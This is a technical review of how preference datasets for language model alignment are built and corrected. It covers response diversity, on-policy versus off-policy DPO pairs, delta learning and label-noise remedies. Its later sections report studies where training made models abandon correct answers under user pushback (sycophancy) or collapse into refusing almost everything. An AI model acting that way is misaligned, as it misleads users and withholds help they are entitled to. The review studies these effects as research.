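Even a perfect labeler can only choose from the responses offered. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about viewpoints, which can't appear in recorded preferences if no candidate response expresses them. The purpose of making responses differ here is to find out what people want.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. One was a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had selected the other three to represent opposite ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them.

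Most of the requests concerned two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

The participants' choices varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced response. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Their range included only 41% of the participants' scores.

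That figure probably overstates how poorly the models' answers suit people. Participants picked the default answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, where the rate was lowest, and the main analysis left those choices out. Default answers mostly expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so excluding them moves people's measured preferences away from the models' answers.

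Chance also accounts for some of the spread between people. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions. If these were split evenly, an American participant's score on each dimension would rest on only about three choices once the defaults were excluded. If people picked at random among the three selected responses, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking whether people's choices on half the requests predict their choices on the other half would show how much of the spread is stable.

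The lack of variety in the models' answers doesn't depend on those individual scores. Averaged over the models, a set of four independently drawn responses included at least one expressing traditional values 15% of the time and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect, because more randomness in word choice doesn't necessarily produce more variety in values.

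The researchers then asked each model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values", without naming any. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, meaning that having one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely to appear in it.

GPT-4o's answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. All four independent draws began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the deliberately diverse set, one response said that life isn't all about productivity, and another suggested spending just five minutes on the task.

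The instruction almost certainly made the model express traditional values more often, as well as spreading them across sets, because negative correlation alone can't explain such a large increase. If every draw had the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage would imply a chance of about 4%. Four responses with a 4% chance each can cover at most 16% of sets, however they are correlated. Reaching 60% requires an average chance of at least 15%.

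Independent sampling would need about 23 draws at a 4% chance per draw to reach the same coverage, and more if the chance varies between requests. Asking for variety takes much less sampling, but the responses show what the model can write when asked, so they are poor evidence of what it ordinarily tends to write.

Variety can also come from outside the model. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its options from Reddit comments, choosing ones that are relevant to the request but differ from each other in meaning, emotional tone and popularity.

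### Training on deliberately diverse responses

Zhang and colleagues tested whether variety helps training, using about 5,500 prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations about values and other topics. They prepared three sets of candidate responses: independent draws from Llama 3.3 70B, deliberately diverse responses from the same Llama model, and PRISM's original responses from 21 models. In each set, a GPT-4o judge chose the response that best expressed a particular value.

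They then tried to teach that value to two Llama models by four methods, including DPO. The same judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the original. These are its win rates for Llama 3.1 8B after DPO, where 50% means no change:

| Value to be learned | Independent draws, one model | Independent draws, 21 models | Diverse responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
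| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Diverse responses from one model worked better than ordinary responses from 21 models for every value in the table. Across all methods and both Llama models, the diverse responses had the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was teaching survival values to the smaller model through examples in the prompt.

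Ties probably explain part of the difference. When candidates expressed a value equally well, the researchers broke the tie arbitrarily. Sets of similar responses would produce many such ties, and their labels would be effectively random no matter how skilled the judge was.

The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results, so the win rates measure how well the models learned that judge's idea of a value. On 120 hand-labeled comparisons, the judge's accuracy was 85.8% for the traditional and secular-rational dimension and 78.3% for the other. The researchers argue that comparing the three datasets is still fair because they all used the same judge. That is reasonable for testing whether models can learn the judge's preferences, but it doesn't show that people would recognize the same improvement.

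The GRPO results are harder to interpret than the DPO results because the win rates reflect the training penalty as well as the data. The researchers often used a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model when training on diverse responses. For example, when they taught survival values to the 70-billion-parameter model, the penalty was 0.05 with diverse responses and 0.4 with either set of independent draws. They raised the penalty because some models trained on ordinary draws collapsed into refusals or answered "no" to almost everything.

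The test also favored the intervention, since the instruction asked for diverse values and the evaluation measured values. Zhang and colleagues consider the evidence for deliberate variety weaker than the evidence that ordinary sampling produces too little variety. An instruction to vary values may not increase differences in accuracy or depth, and it may make the responses less natural.

The researchers then collected Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The first turn of each conversation offered three deliberately diverse responses and one default response. Unlike in RLCD, people chose the winner, so a trace of the instruction is rewarded only if it accompanies something they prefer. The researchers still had to tell the model to avoid openings such as "From Y perspective", which would have revealed that the responses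 were made to differ.

Collecting varied responses also doesn't guarantee that people will choose based on the intended difference. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators actually express. If one response is more religious than the other and also shorter, people may choose it only because it is shorter.

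## What do comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data show?

Developers can also get varied responses from other models, which makes the data off-policy. Many experiments compare such data with pairs drawn from the model being trained, and their results conflict. Much of the conflict comes from other differences between the datasets besides the source of the responses.

Suppose a developer replaces a small model's own responses with responses from several larger models. The preferred responses will probably be better. The two responses in each pair will usually differ more, so chance will reverse fewer labels. The pairs will also include behavior that the small model seldom produces. If training then works better, any of these changes could be the reason.

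In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on its own responses. DPO on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model improved it by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. The paper concludes that the source of the data matters here and its quality does not. But the smaller model probably writes worse responses than EuroLLM-9B, so the comparison can't separate the effects of source and quality.

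### The case for each source

On-policy pairs contain the mistakes that the model itself makes. If it invents a citation in 20% of its responses to a prompt, 32% of pairs will contain one response with an invented citation and one without. The labels can then teach it to stop. Responses from other models might never include that mistake, and might instead include mistakes that this model would almost never make. Making those even rarer barely changes its behavior.

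Off-policy pairs can show good behavior that a model rarely produces. If a model asks a useful clarifying question 1% of the time, only about 4% of sets of four sampled responses will contain one, whereas another model might ask one in half its responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows in a related theorem that DPO does not directly raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the pairs. In practice, that probability can still rise if training favors similar responses.

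Several studies from 2024 favored on-policy data. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them, by Tajwar and colleagues, concluded that methods using on-policy sampling generally work better. Lambert describes this as a common assumption among developers but adds that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented".

*More is Less* (2025), which used 10,000 safety prompts, provides later support. Models trained on their own responses, ranked by a reward model, were the hardest to trick into harmful answers. But some of the alternative datasets paired the model's responses with GPT-4o's, so those pairs had consistent differences in style alongside any differences in safety.

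### Equal score gaps

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, removed one of these confounds. For each prompt, they collected four responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT and four from other open models, and Llama 3.1 70B scored each response from 0 to 9. They then trained the Tulu model with DPO on 30,000 pairs and averaged its results on six benchmarks.

One experiment varied how much of the data came from the Tulu model while keeping the distribution of score gaps the same. Pairing one Tulu response with each of the external responses worked best, beating purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56. Purely on-policy pairs therefore scored about 1.2 points lower than purely off-policy ones.

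The experiment did not match absolute scores, which matter a great deal. In a separate test with matched gaps, He and colleagues found that pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 did 9.35 points better than pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. If the external responses were somewhat better than Tulu's, that alone could explain why purely on-policy pairs did worst. It wouldn't easily explain why mixed pairs beat purely external ones, so that 1.38-point advantage is better evidence that some on-policy data helps.

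Matching the measured gaps also doesn't match the true ones. A judge's scores contain errors, and a gap between two draws from one model is more likely to be an error than an equal gap between two models. If $V$ is the variance of the true gaps and $E$ is the variance that errors add, then under bell-curve assumptions

$$\text{average true gap} = \frac{V}{V+E} \times \text{measured gap}$$

Suppose the judge's errors have the same variance as the quality of one model's responses, and differences between models add twice that variance. A measured gap of 2 would then correspond to an average true gap of 1.0 for same-model pairs and 1.5 for cross-model pairs. The purely on-policy pairs may therefore have had noisier labels even though their measured gaps were the same.

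The researchers also tested what happens when the source determines the label. In one dataset, a high-scoring Tulu response always beat a low-scoring external one, and in another the roles were reversed:

| Training data | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Mixed pairs, either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
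| Tulu response always preferred | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| External response always preferred | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

All three datasets were half on-policy, so the share of on-policy data can't explain these differences. When the external response was always preferred, training made the model slightly worse. He et al. suggest that the model learned superficial differences between the sources, and that training it to always reject its own responses destabilized it.

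### Moderate gaps and low-variance prompts

*AIR* also compared pairs with different score gaps. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 beat pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.29 points on average, and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. The researchers attribute this to small gaps being noisy and large ones too easy. But on a scale from 0 to 9, a gap of at least 4 means that the rejected response scored 5 or less. The comparison balanced the number of pairs but apparently not the absolute scores, so pairs with wide gaps may have done badly partly because they contained poor responses.

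Prompts mattered too. The researchers scored responses from five models to each prompt and grouped the prompts by the variance of the scores. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 worked best, with gains of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on ArenaHard over prompts with higher variance. (On both tests, a judge compares a model's answers with another model's.)

This is surprising, since similar scores make labels noisy. The researchers think such prompts teach subtle distinctions. The models may also have all answered these prompts well, since scores that are nearly all 8 or 9 can't vary much. Part of the benefit of low variance might then come, again, from good responses.

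When the researchers combined their recommendations, using 14,000 pairs, the average score rose from 40.37 to 45.68:

| Change, in the order added | Gain |
|---|---|
| Judge scores each response separately instead of side by side | 1.78 |
| Moderate score gaps | 0.45 |
| Higher absolute scores | 1.36 |
| Mixed on-policy and off-policy pairs | 0.65 |
| Low-variance prompts | 1.07 |

Mixing the sources accounted for only about an eighth of the total. Changing how the judge scored the responses made nearly three times as much difference, though a different order might give different shares.

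### A result that depends on the model

Sun and colleagues trained three models for two rounds each. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a variety of models, and the on-policy pairs came from the model in training. PairRM, a small preference model, labeled both kinds. The table shows how many points each round added to the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

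| Round | Data for that round | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Off-policy | +3.1 | +12.7 | +0.2 |
| First | On-policy | +9.5 | +5.6 | −1.6 |
| Second, after off-policy | Off-policy | +0.1 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Second, after off-policy | On-policy | +12.8 | +12.5 | −1.1 |
| Second, after on-policy | Off-policy | +2.3 | +8.5 | +1.5 |
| Second, after on-policy | On-policy | +10.5 | +5.5 | +1.3 |

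On-policy data worked better for Llama-3 every time, and off-policy data worked better for Phi-2, which barely improved. Zephyr initially gained more from off-policy data, but after one round of training on it, on-policy data worked much better.

The proposed explanation for this is that training has two stages. In the first, called preference injection, a model can't yet produce many good responses and needs diverse examples. In the second, called preference fine-tuning, the model can find good responses on its own, and their quality matters more.

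To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs in which Llama-3 had written both responses. These are off-policy for Zephyr but are still same-model pairs. They were better than UltraFeedback's responses and less diverse:

| Source of both responses | Zephyr's gain, first round | Zephyr's gain after a round of UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Various models (UltraFeedback) | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3 | +5.4 | +8.6 |
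| Zephyr | +5.6 | +12.5 |

In the first round, pairs written by Zephyr and Llama-3 helped almost equally, while UltraFeedback's pairs helped more than twice as much. Diversity could explain UltraFeedback's advantage, but so could less noisy labels, since pairs from different models probably had larger reward gaps. The control did not separate these effects.

In the second round, the apparent benefit of on-policy data depends on adjusting the win rates for length. Zephyr's own pairs did about 4 points better than Llama-3's with the adjustment, but the unadjusted win rates were 36.9% and 37.0%.

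Sun and colleagues determine which stage a model has reached by having the preference model choose between its responses and the off-policy ones. If the model's own responses win more than half the time, it should train on them. (The paper's formula for this win rate swaps the two counts, but the algorithm and the results make the intention clear.) Llama-3's responses initially won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%.

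The rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 DPO comparisons across five models. A simpler reading is that developers should usually train on whichever source has the better responses, though Zephyr's first round shows that quality isn't the only factor. The rule can also fail badly. With SLiC-HF, another training method, it selected on-policy data for Llama-3 after a round of off-policy data, and the model's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

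### The quality of the preferred response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* measured quality and gap size more directly. It used the same Tulu model as *AIR*, a reward model to score several responses to each prompt, and AlpacaEval 2 as the main test:

| Change to the training pairs | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Better preferred responses, similar gaps | 7.1 to 8.7 points |
| Wider gaps, preferred responses of roughly similar quality | 3.0 to 4.6 points |
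| Wider gaps, identical preferred responses | 0.8 to 1.4 points |

The second row overstates the effect of the gap, because the preferred responses were also somewhat better in the wide-gap datasets. The comparison in the last row avoids this problem because only the rejected response changes.

These results suggest that the preferred response matters far more than the gap, at least for open-ended answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, hardly depended on either, staying between 78.6% and 80.8% across all the UltraFeedback datasets that varied one response's quality.

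The paper also replaced some of the rejected responses with the Tulu model's own. With good preferred responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and 20% raised it to 39.2. With poor preferred responses, the score rose by only about 2 points, from 25.8. Since the average quality of the preferred responses stayed the same, this is fairly clean evidence that a small amount of on-policy data can help. The gap may have changed too, but the last row of the table suggests this matters little. However, the score on a truthfulness test fell by about 2 points with the good responses.

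This seems to conflict with the poor result in *AIR* when external responses always beat Tulu's. A formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests an explanation. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of preferred responses, $\pi_l$ is the distribution of rejected ones, and the two are independent, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

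When the rejected responses come from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, this is $\pi_w$, so the model learns to imitate the preferred responses. When $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so small differences between the sources become extreme, as in the example of responses that open with "Sorry".

This overshoot should not occur if the rejected responses always come from the latest version of the model, because the difference between preferred and rejected responses disappears as the model approaches the external responses. The paper tested this setup with good external responses from UltraFeedback. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7 to 37.6, compared with 35.8 when the model was trained only to imitate those responses. Preferring external responses to a model's own is therefore not harmful in itself. The fixed set of rejected responses may have caused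 much of the trouble in *AIR*, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

### Learning from two weak models

The same paper says it is unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its preferred examples. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that a model can, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses.

Its simplest test used the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 of them. The researchers trained it either with DPO or by imitation alone:

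| Training | Preferred or imitated response | Rejected response | Sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections reduced the number of sections it wrote, as expected. Training it to prefer three sections to two taught it to keep adding sections until nearly every word was a heading, even though no training response had more than three. When both responses in a pair had three sections, the number barely changed, so the effect came from the difference between the responses.

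The DPO formula is consistent with this result. With a small $\beta$, DPO moves the policy well past the preferred responses in whatever direction separates them from the rejected ones. This is an improvement if it makes answers more accurate, but not if it produces 81 headings.

The researchers then tried the idea on a full-scale dataset. The original Tulu 3 recipe used strong models to write the responses and GPT-4o to choose between them. The new version used only two small models for the same prompts and always preferred the larger one's response:

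| Preference data for Tulu 3 8B SFT | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the Tulu model before training. GPT-4o also rated its responses lower than the preferred ones in the original data, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. Training on pairs that used Qwen's responses as the preferred ones nevertheless matched training on the original pairs. GPT-4o's labels agreed with the rule of always preferring the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, and training with those labels instead gave a similar benchmark average of 62.9.

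Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then leveled off. Training the Tulu model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 14- or 32-billion one made it worse. The researchers suspect that this training lowered the probability of rejected responses that were much better than the Tulu model's own.

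These results are hard to reconcile with the finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred response matters most. In both papers, very weak preferred responses limit the gains, and widening the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses eventually stops helping. Their results differ on whether improving the preferred responses still helps once they reach the trained model's own level. One paper varied quality only by using a reward model to choose among responses, and the other only by changing which model wrote them.

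### Why a difference between weak models can help

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proves a version of its claim for a simple classifier. Each model is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on how closely it points toward the correct answer. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of the angle between the student's arrow and the correct one, and let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the same for the preferred and rejected teachers. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' arrows. At first, this helps if

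$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing error. The first term is positive whenever the preferred teacher is better, even if both teachers are worse than the student. If the errors point in random directions, $s$ is close to zero in a high-dimensional space. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student whose accuracy is 80%.

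Language models' errors are unlikely to be this independent. Models learn from similar text, and two models from one family may differ consistently in length and format. The theorem allows for harmful differences through $s$, but it doesn't determine how large they are in real data.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the idea to reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model over those from a 3-billion-parameter model. On math problems, this worked about as well as pairing correct with incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Taking the preferred solutions from stronger models barely improved math results further but steadily improved results on science and code.

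They also tested pairs in which Nemotron-4B wrote both solutions, choosing the pairs according to whether the final answers were correct. Preferring correct to incorrect solutions raised the trained model's math accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%. The other three combinations, including preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones, also raised it, to at least 71.9%.

Lee and colleagues infer that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But incorrect solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average, so if the inference were right, training the model to prefer them should do harm. An improvement from preferring either correct or incorrect solutions suggests that something about the training helped regardless of the labels. A control with random labels would measure how much it helped.

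### Stable differences that come with the data

When one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, any stable difference between them predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the other's, then guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

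$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the preferred model uses lists 80% of the time and the other model uses them 30% of the time, looking for a list correctly identifies the preferred model's response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models won't change that.

The researchers rewrote the responses in an existing dataset, using one pair of models at a time and always marking the larger model's response as preferred. The original dataset had responses from many models and labels from a judge. OLMo 2 1B SFT, a small open model, improved by 4.80 points on the original data but lost 0.14 points on average across the single-pair versions. Six other models also did worse on single-pair data.

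This contradicts the earlier success with pairs from two Qwen models, which also raised the average score of OLMo 2 7B SFT from 50.0 to 55.0. The studies trained different models and used pairs written by different models, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

Curci and colleagues attribute the poor results to stylistic shortcuts. The preferred response was longer in about 82% of their Qwen 3 pairs and 87% of their Gemma 2 pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs were nearly balanced in length but still gave poor results. For math problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate preferred from rejected responses well in one dataset and perfectly in another.

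To test their explanation, they generated responses with nine models and still labeled the stronger model's response in each pair as preferred. Compared with using single pairs of models, this raised the average result for three of the four trained models by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The gains remained well below those from the original dataset. Using more models apparently helps a little, but having a judge read the responses may help more.

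Stable differences can also change a model's disposition in ways that the pairs don't show. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. In half of its preference pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger Qwen model gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

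Training on those Qwen pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Yet the full dataset contained almost no conversations in which a user corrected the model, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

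In the DPO formula, this ratio between teachers takes the place of $\pi_w/\pi_l$. For two independent draws from one model, the ratio is 1 before anyone labels them, so same-model pairs should not transfer a tendency in this way. They could still transfer one if the labels consistently favored features associated with it. Blank and colleagues did not test same-model pairs, but their results suggest that comparisons of data sources should measure changes in behavior as well as benchmark scores.

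*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that another tendency, a preference for harmless options, rose sharply during DPO in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. It did not appear in the Think version of Olmo 3, whose preference data compared strong and weak reasoning. The two versions also differed in their earlier training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### What developers do now

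Recent open models differ in where their preference pairs come from. Olmo 3 7B was trained on 125,000 of the Qwen pairs, 125,000 that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Curci and colleagues note that Olmo 3's developers found the first two kinds complementary. LLM-jp-4's developers instead used the best and worst of four responses from the model they were about to train.

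*OffSeeker* (2026), which studies a model that carries out research tasks, also uses the model's own output. It collected several attempts at each task, paired each of the two best with each of the two worst, and kept only the pairs in which the preferred attempt had a strictly higher score. This left about 21,000 pairs.

These choices partly reflect cost. On-policy pairs require new responses for every model, while an off-policy dataset can be reused. In the delta learning experiment, small models wrote the preferred responses with about 6% of the computing power used originally, and skipping GPT-4o's labels saved about $10,000. A recipe's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its data work best.

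### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Two questions need separate answers. One is whether it matters that the model being trained wrote the responses. The other is whether it matters that a single model wrote both. Four datasets would separate them:

| | One model wrote both responses | Two models wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the model being trained | Two of its own draws | One of its own and one external |
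| External only | Two draws from one external model | One draw from each of two external models |

Sun and colleagues included three of these for Zephyr, omitting only the mixed pairs. The study by He and colleagues included the mixed pairs but did not test draws from a single external model.

All four datasets should have the same prompts, labeler and number of pairs, and their responses should match in length and format. The preferred responses should be equally good across datasets, and so should the rejected ones, which also makes the average quality gap equal. When the responses come from two models, each model's response should be preferred half the time on every type of prompt, so that recognizing which model wrote a response doesn't help predict which one is preferred.

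Matching responses on a single quality score does not ensure that their true quality matches. Suppose one model's responses have an average quality of 6 and another's have an average of 8, and the judge's errors vary as much as the true quality of each model's responses. Among responses that score 8, the first model's have an average true quality of only 7, because the judge scored many of them too high by chance, while the second model's average 8. The researchers should therefore score the selected responses again and adjust the selection until the new averages agree. This is easier if the external models are about as good as the one being trained, such as models built from the same base with different training data.

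The range of behavior is harder to equalize, because part of the case for off-policy data is that it shows new behavior. The experiment could measure how much the responses to each prompt differ in meaning, first compare datasets with equal variety, and then let the variety differ. Another version could resample the model's responses during training, since fixed on-policy pairs soon become outdated.

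The experiment should also start from at least one weak and one strong model, because Phi-2 and Llama-3 gave opposite results. Each dataset needs several training runs. If identical runs typically vary by 0.7 points, detecting a 1-point difference with 80% probability takes about eight runs per dataset. The final tests should use a judge that was not used for labeling. They should also measure how often the model refuses and how often it agrees with users' mistakes, because two datasets can produce models with the same benchmark average but quite different dispositions.

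## What can be corrected after the data are collected?

Developers often have to work with a finished dataset. If some of its labels look doubtful, they can change the training loss, or relabel or drop the affected pairs. Each remedy relies on an assumption about the noise, and if that assumption is wrong, the remedy can do more harm than leaving the labels alone.

### One flip rate for every label

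The simplest assumption is that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of pointing the wrong way, whatever the responses are like. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the DPO loss for such flips. With $h$ as DPO's margin, a label's ordinary loss is $\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$, or $\ell(-h)$ if the label pointed the other way. Robust DPO combines the two:

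$$\hat{\ell}(h) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, the observed label's loss gets a weight of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and the reversed label's loss gets a weight of −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. Suppose the correct label for a pair has loss $\ell(h)$. The observed label is correct 80% of the time and reversed 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is

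$$0.8\,[1.33\,\ell(h) - 0.33\,\ell(-h)] + 0.2\,[1.33\,\ell(-h) - 0.33\,\ell(h)] = \ell(h)$$

The $\ell(-h)$ terms cancel, leaving the loss that a correct label would have given. At a margin of 1, for example, that loss is 0.31. The corrected loss is −0.02 when the observed label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong, and these average to 0.31 when weighted by how often each occurs.

The correction removes the bias but not the randomness. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

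Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it as robust DPO does, using $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(h) + \varepsilon\ell(-h)$. This shrinks the learned margin further. If the true reward gap is 2 and 20% of labels are reversed, ordinary DPO with unlimited data learns a margin of 0.99, label smoothing 0.56 and robust DPO 2. Smoothing is more useful against memorization, because it caps the margin of a perfectly fitted label at 1.39, whereas ordinary DPO sets no limit. Robust DPO makes memorization worse, because the subtracted term lets the loss fall without limit as the margin grows.

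Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on movie reviews. GPT-2 Large wrote four reviews from each opening, a sentiment classifier ranked them, and the researchers reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. Both reviews in each pair came from the same model, but the researchers had dropped pairs with nearly equal scores and added noise at a single rate, so the data fitted the method's assumption exactly.

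### When the flips are close calls

The Bradley–Terry model already expects the worse response to win many near-ties without any flips. Suppose a developer finds that 20% of labels favor the worse response and sets $\varepsilon$ to 20%, although all of them came from this ordinary randomness. Robust DPO then corrects for the same noise twice:

| True reward gap | How often the better response wins | Gap that robust DPO learns |
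|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.04 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 3.72 |
| 2 | 88% | No finite value |

If a fifth of the labels were reversed, the better response could win at most 80% of the time. In the last row it wins more often than that, so the corrected loss has no minimum and training keeps widening the margin.

A small $\beta$ magnifies the error. For the model that refuses 30% of the time, a 55% preference for refusals leads to an optimal refusal rate of 76% at $\beta = 0.1$. An unneeded correction for a 20% flip rate would raise the optimal rate to 93%.

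The method also fails when the flips are real but unevenly spread. If half the pairs have a gap of 2 and no flips, and the other half have a gap of 0.5 and a 40% flip rate, the average flip rate is 20%, as the developer assumed. But robust DPO pushes the margins of the clear pairs toward infinity and learns a gap of only 0.16 for the close ones.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated label flips that depended on the pair. With 10% of the labels reversed, Pythia 1B trained with robust DPO ordered 65.9% of clean UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, compared with 61.8% for ordinary DPO. With 40% reversed, robust DPO's accuracy fell to 47.7%, below ordinary DPO (51.9%) and guessing (50%).

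### Ties and grades

Labeling a pair as a tie avoids the random update that a forced choice would add to training. If the tie counts as half a win for each response, it produces no update in a model that starts with a margin of zero between them.

The graded preferences that developers usually discard can help too. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat the grades as intervals on the scale of reward gaps and learn the boundaries between them from the data. If ties lie between $-\zeta$ and $\zeta$, the chance of a tie at reward gap $\Delta$ is

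$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\zeta - \Delta) - \sigma(-\zeta - \Delta)$$

With $\zeta = 1$, annotators call 46% of pairs a tie when the gap is 0 and 22% when the gap is 2. Similar formulas give the chances of "slightly better" and the stronger grades.

Earlier methods set these values by hand. One of them converts four grades into preference probabilities of 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, which fixes the reward gap for "negligibly better" at 0.62. The researchers compared their approach with three such methods on two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks. The version with symmetric boundaries had the best average in 7 of the 12 comparisons, so it is a good default but not consistently the best.

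They also compared it with a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. Errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average margin by which the reward model preferred the wrong response fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in margins is harder to interpret because the method penalizes large boundaries to stop them from growing without limit, which probably also shrinks the whole scale of rewards.

Learned boundaries can compensate for some of annotators' habits. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every grade by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original grades. Replacing a quarter of the grades at random did no visible harm either.

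### Several votes on one pair

When several people label a pair of responses, developers often keep only the majority's choice. This reduces noise but exaggerates weak preferences. If each person has a 60% chance of preferring the better response, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time. A reward model trained on such majorities would learn a reward gap of 0.77 between the two responses, instead of the 0.41 it would learn from the individual labels.

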